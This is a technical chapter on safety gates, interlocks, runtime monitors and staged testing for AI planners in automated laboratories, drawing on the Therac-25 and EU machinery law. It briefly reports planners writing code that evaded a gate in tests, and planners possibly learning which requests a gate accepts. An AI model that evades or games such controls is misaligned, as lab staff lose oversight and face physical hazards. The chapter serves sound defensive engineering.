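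This would catch a thermometer that stops reporting, but not one that reads 10 K low, because the monitor would accept its fresh, plausible readings. A monitor can also be too slow. At 75 °C and full power this flask warms by about 0.4 K per second, so a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds could miss the moment it passes 80 °C. Zhang and colleagues include the timing of readings among the things a laboratory has to assess on its own hardware, but they have not yet done this assessment themselves.

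A cut-out with its own sensor handles the 10 K error without any of this. If it opens at 85 °C, it cuts the heater's power a little over two minutes after the flask passes 75 °C. But a cut-out set at 90 °C would never open, because the flask would level off at 88 °C and stay there until somebody noticed.

Comparing two independent thermometers before heating would reveal the error even earlier, and *Safe-SDL* recommends requiring agreement between independent sensors for critical steps. But software that compares the readings can only switch the heater off through the normal controls, which won't work if the heater's relay is stuck on. Cutting the power then requires a separate switch.

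### Therac-25

The Therac-25 is the standard example of the danger of replacing hardware protection with software. Between 1985 and 1987, this radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. The machine could treat patients with a low-current electron beam or with X-rays made by a far more intense beam, which was safe only with the right equipment in its path. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to ensure that the equipment was in place, but for the Therac-25 the company relied mainly on software.

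In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed changes made within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, so the machine fired with a dangerous mixture of settings. Its display showed a dose far below the prescribed one because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors.

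The Therac-20 had a related software error, but there it blew fuses and injured nobody. The interlocks had protected patients from a fault that no one had discovered, and this kind of protection is the main reason to use interlocks with a planner. A cut-out that opens at 85 °C does so regardless of which mistake heated the flask, even if nobody thought to write a gate rule against that mistake.

### How interlocks fail

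An interlock can fail while the equipment keeps running normally. For example, the contacts of a heater's cut-out relay can weld together when they switch a large current. The heater still warms and cools normally because the controller uses a different switch, but the relay can no longer break the circuit. Using two relays in series helps, since both would have to weld before the cut-out failed, provided that someone tests each one separately.

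Sensors drift. A cut-out that opened at 85 °C when new may open at 95 °C after a few years in a hot, corrosive fume hood. If it drifts the other way, it interrupts harmless experiments, and people lose patience with it.

Bypasses often begin when somebody bridges a heater's cut-out with a piece of wire to finish an urgent run or service the heater, then forgets to remove the wire. A key-operated bypass that turns itself off after an hour is safer. The gate should also be able to read the bypass switch's position and refuse every heating request while the bypass is on. The planner should have no way to operate the bypass.

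An interlock may also share a part with the system it protects. If the cut-out uses the controller's thermometer and it reads 10 K low, both devices act on the wrong temperature. If the cooling pump and its failure alarm share a fuse, a blown fuse stops the pump and silences the alarm. Builders can avoid the worst of these failures by designing the interlock so that the heater's circuit opens whenever the interlock loses power.

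An interlock can work as designed and still cause harm by stopping the equipment. For example, if an emergency stop cuts power to the whole bench while a flask contains unreacted reagent, the heater and feed pump stop, as they should, but so do the stirrer and the cooling. The reaction continues. If the reagent has settled into a separate layer, restarting the stirrer can mix it in all at once and release heat suddenly.

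The laboratory therefore has to decide what should stop and what should keep running. For this flask, the interlock should cut the heater and feed pump but leave the stirrer and cooling on, preferably with backup power. *Safe-SDL* also points to relief valves and rupture disks, which need somewhere safe to vent but release excess pressure mechanically, without power, even if the control system has failed completely.

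A simpler option is to make the dangerous state impossible. *Safe-SDL* suggests doing this by limiting the total energy available in high-temperature work, where heating can exceed 3,000 K within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react. For the invented heater, that would mean buying a weaker one. If full power supplied 0.09 K per second instead of 0.5, the flask would settle at 79 °C even with the relay stuck on. Heating it from 25 °C to 60 °C would take about ten minutes instead of a little over one. For many experiments, removing the hazard is worth the slower heating.

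### How often an interlock fails when needed

Because these failures are usually silent, laboratories need proof tests, which periodically check whether an interlock would still act. For the cut-out, someone could warm its sensor past 85 °C and check with a meter that the heater loses power. Pressing a "test" button may check only the electronics and miss a welded relay.

The risk depends on how often the interlock fails, how often people test it, and how often it has to act. Each time it has to act is called a demand, and a demand is unprotected if the interlock has already failed.

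Suppose the interlock fails silently at a constant rate of *λ* per year, a proof test every *T* years finds and repairs any failure, and demands arrive at random at a rate of *D* per year. (*T* is now a time, not a temperature.) If the interlock fails at time *s* after a test, *T* − *s* years remain until the next one. The chance of at least one demand in that time is

1 − e^(−*D*(*T* − *s*)).

When failures are rare, one is about equally likely at any point between tests. Averaging this chance over all values of *s* from 0 to *T* gives

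1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*).

Multiplying by the number of failures per year gives the yearly rate of unprotected demands:

*λ*[1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)].

This assumes that the first unprotected demand reveals the failure and someone then repairs the interlock. Each failure can therefore cause at most one unprotected demand, so the rate cannot exceed *λ*.

The table shows the number of unprotected demands per year for one interlock, assuming a dangerous failure rate of *λ* = 0.00876 per year (one per million hours).

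| Demands on the interlock | Yearly proof test | Monthly proof test |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| One a year | 0.0032 | 0.0004 |
| One a week | 0.0086 | 0.0068 |

With yearly tests, raising the demand rate from once in ten years to once a week makes an unprotected demand, one that occurs while the interlock is not working, about 20 times as likely. Even at the weekly rate, a single heater would have an unprotected demand about once in 116 years. But a laboratory with 50 such heaters would expect one about every two years and four months, compared with one every 47 years at the lower rate.

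More frequent testing doesn't solve the problem. Monthly tests cut the rate by a factor of nearly 12 for rare demands but by only about a fifth for weekly demands, because the next demand usually arrives before the next test. Frequent demands expose a failed interlock sooner, but only because the flask overheats.

The weekly figure is also optimistic for an unattended laboratory. If a flask overheats at night, then cools down and leaves no obvious trace, nobody repairs the cut-out and the next demand is unprotected too. With yearly tests, this interlock would be out of order about 0.44% of the time. At 52 demands a year, each heater would have about 0.23 unprotected demands a year, or one every four to five years. Frequent switching can also wear out the contacts and raise *λ*.

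The standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, make a similar distinction. IEC 61508, the general international standard, sorts protective systems into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most reliable. It rates systems that have to act at most once a year by their chance of failing when needed, and 0.44% is within the range for level 2. It rates systems that have to act more often by their rate of dangerous failures per hour, and one per million hours reaches only level 1. The same cut-out therefore drops a level if the equipment uses it every week. Each level also requires good design and testing, not just a low failure rate.

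Adding a second cut-out helps less when both can fail from the same cause. If two of these interlocks failed independently, both would be out of order about 1 time in 39,000. If one failure in 20 affects both, for instance because they share a power supply or the same technician set them wrongly, that rises to about 1 in 4,000.

A planner should therefore never use an interlock as a routine limit. It might do so merely because requesting full power and heating until the cut-out acts is the fastest way to reach 80 °C. The laboratory should set the gate's bounds and the runtime monitor's limits far enough below the cut-out point that normal work never reaches it. If the cut-out does open, the campaign should pause until a person has found the cause and reset it by hand. Otherwise the planner could retry, and each retry would place another demand on the interlock.

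### Simulation failures and interlock failures compared

Simulation and interlocks are both necessary, partly because they fail differently. A simulation that leaves out a liquid film produces the same error every time, but a relay in an interlock can work one day and have its contacts weld shut the next.

| | Simulation | Interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Missing physics, an outdated record of the bench or a wrong limit | A stuck contact, a drifting sensor, a bypass or a poor choice of what to stop |
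| Repeatability | The same inputs give the same wrong verdict | It may work many times before it fails, then usually stays failed until repair |
| Visibility | The plan passes, and the error may appear in the measurements | Often none until a demand or a proof test |
| Ageing | The software doesn't wear out, but it becomes inaccurate as the laboratory changes | Contacts wear, sensors drift and parts corrode |
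| Common causes | The simulator and the gate use the same wrong limit or sample record | The interlock and the controller share a sensor, a power supply or a wrong setting |
| Test that reveals it | Comparing predictions with independent measurements under varied conditions | Creating the trip condition safely and confirming that the device stops |

One mistake can defeat both the simulator and the cut-out. If a chemist enters too high a decomposition temperature for a mixture, and the laboratory uses that number in the simulator and to set the cut-out, the plan passes simulation and the cut-out acts too late. Proof tests would miss the error because the cut-out would still open at its set temperature. Somebody has to check the decomposition temperature against a separate source or a measurement on a small sample.

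### The EU Machinery Regulation

Part of this becomes a legal matter in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period. Later changes to the EU's AI law didn't move the date, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* still gives as 20 January.

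The new rules matter most when machine learning performs a safety function. Gowling WLG reports that a notified body (an independent, authorised product assessor) must certify safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Machinery with such behaviour must also stay within defined limits however it evolves. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from corruption and ensure that an attacker's interference cannot make their machines hazardous.

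Under these rules, a model that learned when to switch off the heater could need certification. A thermal cut-out with a fixed setting involves no machine learning, so the rules give manufacturers another reason to keep the final stop simple. Gowling WLG writes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification, but the category it describes covers self-evolving behaviour, so it is less clear how the rule applies to a model that no longer changes after training.

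The Next Web suggests that anyone who writes a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed may have written a regulated safety component. This is the outlet's own reading, and it is plausible if people rely on the limit for protection. But a fixed speed limit doesn't evolve, so having an AI planner send the commands wouldn't by itself put the limit in the self-evolving category.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 exempts AI-enabled machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. The aim, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is to keep the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery in one place.

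Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. The objection is fair for the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance. It goes too far if it implies that the Machinery Regulation has no rules for machine learning, since its certification requirement applies from January 2027.

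Article 2(2)(m) exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". Equipment must meet both conditions, special design for research and temporary use, so being in a laboratory isn't enough. A rig that a research group builds for one short project probably qualifies. A commercial liquid handler designed for general sale probably doesn't, and a custom robot cell that a laboratory intends to run for ten years is hard to describe as temporary.

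The exemption removes the manufacturer's obligations under this regulation, so the laboratory may receive a rig that nobody outside the project has assessed. Employers' ordinary workplace-safety duties still apply, so the laboratory then has to identify the hazards, choose the cut-out and proof-test it without an outside assessment.

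## Testing a gate before relying on it

To test whether the gate refuses the right requests, the laboratory has to send it some requests it should refuse and some it should accept, then check what reaches the instruments. A proof test can confirm that a cut-out opens at 85 °C, but it doesn't test which requests the gate refuses.

For example, one call to the `add_reagent` module can add 0.01 to 0.10 mol over 10 to 60 minutes, and at 25 °C the flask can hold at most 0.18 mol of unreacted reagent.

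### A test plan

Before the first test, someone who didn't write the gate's rules should write down the correct result for each request, working from the chemistry rather than the gate's settings. If a typing error in the settings has turned 0.18 into 0.81, a tester who takes the expected results from those settings will wrongly conclude that the gate works.

| Test, in order | Example | Correct result |
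|---|---|---|
| 1. Known-good requests | 0.05 mol over 20 minutes, into a flask at 25 °C | The gate accepts, and the pump delivers 0.05 mol |
| 2. Each limit, just inside and just outside | 0.100 and 0.101 mol, then 10 and 9.9 minutes | The gate accepts the first of each pair and refuses the second |
| 3. Permitted steps in a dangerous combination | Two calls of 0.10 mol, with nothing yet reacted | The gate refuses the second call |
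| 4. Stale or missing sensor data | The thermometer stops reporting, or repeats an old reading | The gate refuses until a fresh reading arrives |
| 5. Lost connection | A tester unplugs the network cable after the pump starts | The gate counts the full dose and doesn't retry |
| 6. Two users at once | Two sessions each request 0.10 mol at the same moment | The gate accepts only one |
| 7. Altered limits | The planner's account tries to raise 0.18 mol to 0.28 | The change fails, and the log records the attempt |
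| 8. Emergency stop | A person presses it with the pump running and three calls waiting | The pump stops and the waiting calls disappear, but stirring and cooling continue |
| 9. Interlock trip | A person uses the heater's own panel to heat water past 85 °C | The cut-out opens, and the gate refuses heating until a person resets it |

The tester sends known-good requests first because a gate that refuses everything would pass most of the later tests. The tester uses a simulated pump or fills the real one with water, since a gate that wrongly accepts a request lets the command through to the pump.

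Software can write many of the limit tests. Zhang and colleagues give a sample description of a heater with a range of 4 to 150 °C, and point out that a tester can use it to generate out-of-range requests and timeouts. Values exactly on a limit are also worth testing, because computers store most decimals inexactly. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A gate that adds up doses may therefore refuse a total exactly at the limit, which is harmless unless someone loosens the limit in response.

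Dangerous combinations of calls are harder to generate, because each call is within its permitted range. Someone has to go through the hazard review and work out which permitted steps could lead to each accident.

The test with two users needs many repeats because a difference of a few milliseconds can determine whether the gate counts the first dose before it checks the second. The tester might send the two requests a hundred times with slightly different delays between them. Repeating most of the other requests adds little, because a gate with fixed rules gives the same answer every time.

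The test of altered limits should also cover a legitimate change. An authorised person lowers the limit from 0.18 to 0.12 mol, and the tester resubmits a plan that passed under the old limit. The ion-trap gate built by Wang and colleagues would fail this part of the test until an operator cleared its stored approvals.

### Five measures

To judge the gate as a whole, the laboratory needs rates and times as well as individual results:

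- unsafe requests accepted, as a share of the unsafe requests sent
- safe requests refused, as a share of the safe requests sent
- faults caught before anything moves, as a share of the faults that testers introduced
- time to a safe state, from the start of the fault until measurements confirm that the equipment is safe
- recovery, the share of faults after which work resumes with the right sample, the right dose and an accurate record

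Requests on which the gate reaches no verdict need a separate count. Otherwise a simulator that often crashes could look like a strict gate.

The fourth measure is timed from the start of the fault, not from its detection. At full power, the invented heater takes about 12 seconds to warm its flask from 80 °C to 85 °C, where the cut-out opens. A monitor that takes 20 seconds to detect the fault is too slow, even if it stops the heater instantly. Runs that never reach a safe state have to stay in the results as failures, because dropping them would make the average look better than it is.

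*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate two of these rates. Its software turns written laboratory rules into runtime monitors for a simulated robot. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks the robot from pouring either one into a container that already holds the other.

The monitors were tested on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. When people translated and checked the rules, the monitors caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly stopped 4 of the safe ones, which means they missed 23% of the unsafe scenarios and refused 13% of the safe ones. When a trained language model translated the rules, the monitors caught 41 unsafe scenarios and wrongly stopped 7 safe ones.

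Every version missed the same 16 unsafe scenarios because the software had no suitable type of monitor for them, so better translation of the rules wouldn't have helped. One missing type would track reactions that give off heat, which is the hazard in `add_reagent`.

Of the 58 scenarios that the best version stopped, 93% were unsafe, but this figure depends on the test's unusual mix of safe and unsafe scenarios. Suppose only one request in 300 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same. In every 300 requests, the monitors would stop about 40 safe ones and catch, on average, less than one dangerous one, so people would soon look for ways to bypass them.

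The tester should also count violations independently of the gate, because a gate can't log a hazard that it can't detect. In *LabGuard*'s main simulation runs, the violation count came from the safety layer's own log, and an independent scorer checked only one pouring task. For `add_reagent`, the tester should weigh the flask after each addition.

### What a low refusal count means

A gate may rarely refuse an action because the planner is good, because the task is easy, or because the gate misses the planner's mistakes. The number of refusals alone can't distinguish between these, as results from *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. In that study, a robot arm brings a solution to pH 5 by pouring liquids and measuring the result. A gate checks whether each action has the right format, fits the progress so far and is physically feasible. For instance, it stops the arm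 from taking the pH meter while still holding a test tube.

Three language models attempted this task in four configurations each, and the number of refusals ranged from 0 to 15. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had none when it chose actions without reasoning between them, but it never reached the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none when it reasoned between actions, and it succeeded. Qwen3.5 had 15 refusals in one configuration and also succeeded. The published table has one result for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the count would vary between repeats.

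The full system also has a memory of earlier runs, including notes on blocked actions. Adding this memory cut the average number of refusals from 6 to 0.67, mostly because refusals of Qwen3.5's requests fell from 15 to 2. The drop could mean that planners learned to work more safely, or only that they learned which requests this particular gate accepts.

A laboratory can test a gate by having a person review a random sample of the requests it accepted. It can also submit requests that the gate should refuse, provided they would be harmless if accepted. For example, a tester could fill a flask with water, set a temporary limit of 40 °C and request 41 °C.

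### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a gate makes no errors in *n* tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 631 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

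The six induced faults that noze reports from the Carnegie Mellon pilot belong in the top row. A system that missed a third of all such faults would still have a 9% chance of catching all six. The ion-trap gate approved 631 calibration scripts, which gives a much tighter bound on how often it refuses safe requests but no evidence about how often it accepts unsafe ones.

To see what these bounds mean, suppose again that a planner makes 30 requests a day and one in 300 is dangerous. If the gate lets through 1% of the dangerous requests, the laboratory can expect it to accept one about every four years. If the gate lets through 39%, that becomes one about every five weeks.

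The formula assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. Hand-picked tests meet neither condition, so the true error rate in use could be well above the calculated bound. Researchers had thought of the six faults themselves, and the 631 scripts covered routine work. If those scripts were variations on 20 templates, they would be closer to 20 independent tests, which would give a bound of 14%.

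A laboratory can get a representative sample of safe requests by drawing at random from the planner's own requests and having people judge them without seeing the gate's decisions. But if only one request in 300 is dangerous, collecting 299 dangerous ones this way would take about 90,000 requests. Testers therefore have to invent most of the dangerous requests, and should treat the resulting bound as a rough guide.

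A laboratory can also overestimate a gate's reliability by repeating the test until the gate passes. A gate with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a batch of 299 tests without an error. If the laboratory runs ten such batches without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one is clean is 40%. After a failure, it should find the cause, fix it and restart the count.

### L3-Bench

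Zhang and colleagues propose a more systematic test, L3-Bench, named after the third of their four levels of autonomy, at which a system adapts to measurements during an experiment. The benchmark has three families of tasks. In the first, a robot arm and a pipetting station dilute samples across a plate. In the second, the system performs a titration, changing the feed rate in response to measurements such as pH or temperature. The third tests recovery from deliberate faults, such as a displaced piece of labware, a slipping gripper, a stiff cap or a communication timeout.

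L3-Bench scores whole episodes. An episode runs from the submission of a task to its completion, rollback or safe termination, so a successful grip or pump command isn't a success in itself. Failed and aborted episodes also count. The main scores are the physical result on a fixed scale, the share of operations that broke at least one safety constraint, and a cost:

*C* = *t* + *η*₁ × (device retries) + *η*₂ × (human interventions).

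Here *t* is the duration of the episode, and the laboratory fixes the two weights beforehand. If it counts a retry as 5 minutes and an intervention as 15, a 60-minute dilution with two retries and one intervention counts as 60 + 10 + 15 = 85 minutes. The added minutes keep a system from looking efficient when a technician repeatedly had to intervene.

To address several of the problems above, testers set the thresholds before they see any results, and they group episodes that share conditions instead of treating them as independent. They also report worst cases, because a good average can hide a rare but severe failure. They label each failed episode with the first event that prevented its completion, such as a planner error, a device fault or a safety stop. Without this rule, a correct safety stop for an overheating flask could be counted as a device failure.

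Its main weakness as a safety test is that it can count only violations of written constraints. For example, a system with no limit on unreacted reagent could have a perfect score up to the point where the flask boils. Zhang and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that an accident-free record has to be interpreted alongside how much the tests covered.

L3-Bench has no results yet. Zhang and colleagues have built a control engine, device connections and a log, but they have not trained the model that the benchmark is meant to test. They also have yet to run the fault-injection trials, test transfer between devices and collect safety statistics from real hardware. Anthropic and its partners are still building safety evaluations for the Model Hardware Standard, and Anthropic plans to publish findings from the preview when it makes the standard open source.

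### The same planner with and without a gate

The most direct evidence would come from running one planner on the same tasks with its gate on and then off. We know of no such trial with a language-model planner on real instruments, though one may exist. *LabEvolver* reports no results with the gate off. The ion-trap group plans to compare its planner with the laboratory's hand-written calibration software, but that comparison would not measure the gate's effect. The PRISM team at Argonne switched off its digital twin, but only for one model and one difficult plan.

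The closest numbers come from *LabGuard*'s simulated pouring task, which Yang and colleagues designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. With the full safety layer on, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and collisions from 1.9 to 0.5. The success rate rose from 10% to 40%, while each episode took about 14% longer. These results are encouraging, but the robot's controller was a weak policy trained to imitate demonstrations, not a language model. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests as few as ten episodes for each setting.

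In *LabGuard*'s headline result, better translation of the written rules reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The monitors were on in both cases, so the result doesn't measure the effect of adding them.

A fair trial would need fresh runs with the gate on and with it off. Replaying a log of old requests isn't enough, because a refusal changes what the planner does next. Both sets of runs should have the same tasks, starting states and planted faults. L3-Bench would allow the gate to be off only in simulation or, after a risk assessment, in a set-up that connects real controllers to simulated equipment and keeps the physical interlocks on.

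Liu and colleagues already have most of what such a trial requires. Their planner completed 23 campaigns on a simulated instrument with the usual checks on. Repeating them with the checks off would show how many injections the planner wastes without a gate. It wouldn't show much about dangerous commands, because a planner choosing among prepared wells has few opportunities to issue them.

### From simulation to unattended runs

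Since nobody can test every request, a laboratory should start with work where a mistake could do little harm and gradually move to work where it could do more. The numbers of trials in this table are suggestions, based on bounds of 1% and 5%. More hazardous work would need stricter bounds.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Events that send the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every planned test gives the expected result, and the gate refuses 299 varied unsafe requests | The gate accepts an unsafe request, or a test command reaches a real device |
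| Hardware without samples | Devices move as the simulation predicted, and every stop is fast enough | A device moves after a refusal, or repeats a command after a lost reply |
| Harmless materials | Amounts and temperatures match the predictions, and every interlock trips when it should | Nobody can explain a difference between prediction and measurement |
| Attended runs | 59 typical runs pass without a dangerous event, and staff can explain every intervention | A person or an interlock has to prevent harm |
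| Unattended runs | To continue, audits of accepted requests stay clean and staff answer alerts in time | An interlock trips, an alert goes unanswered or nobody can explain a command |

The Maryland tests of the ion-trap gate were at the second stage, with live control hardware but no ions. Wang and colleagues have planned a long unattended run but have not yet done it. They hope to learn from it how often the planner writes the kinds of code that evaded the gate in their tests.

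The harmless material should match the real one in the properties that affect the test. Genentech's experience suggests that water is a poor substitute for a protein solution that foams; a thick, soapy liquid would be better. No harmless liquid will reproduce the heat from `add_reagent`, but a small electric heater in the flask can. At 100 watts it releases 10 kJ in 100 seconds, as much heat as 0.10 mol of the reagent. The laboratory can then test the cooling, the runtime monitor and the cut-out without reactive chemicals.

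*PUDA* (2026), which describes software that connects AI agents to laboratory hardware, suggests a suitable way to supervise attended runs. The planner drafts a protocol, explains what it intends to do, and waits for a person's approval before any command that moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. The gate should record its decision before the person decides. Each dangerous request that the gate accepts and the person rejects then counts as a failure of the gate, even though nothing went wrong in the laboratory.

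How far back in testing the system has to go depends on the cause. A changed limit needs new tests in simulation, including reruns of plans that passed under the previous limit. New pump firmware needs tests on empty hardware, and a new reagent needs another hazard review before the system repeats the last three stages. If nobody can find the cause of an event, the system should return to simulation, and unattended work should stop on every module that uses the same gate.

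A laboratory that switches to a new planner should go back at least to attended runs, even if the gate hasn't changed, because the new planner will make different requests. The same applies to a planner that learns from experience, such as *LabEvolver*'s, which changes its behaviour as its memory grows, even though the underlying model stays the same. The laboratory should freeze such a planner's memory before an unattended run, and test an updated memory as it would a new version of the software.
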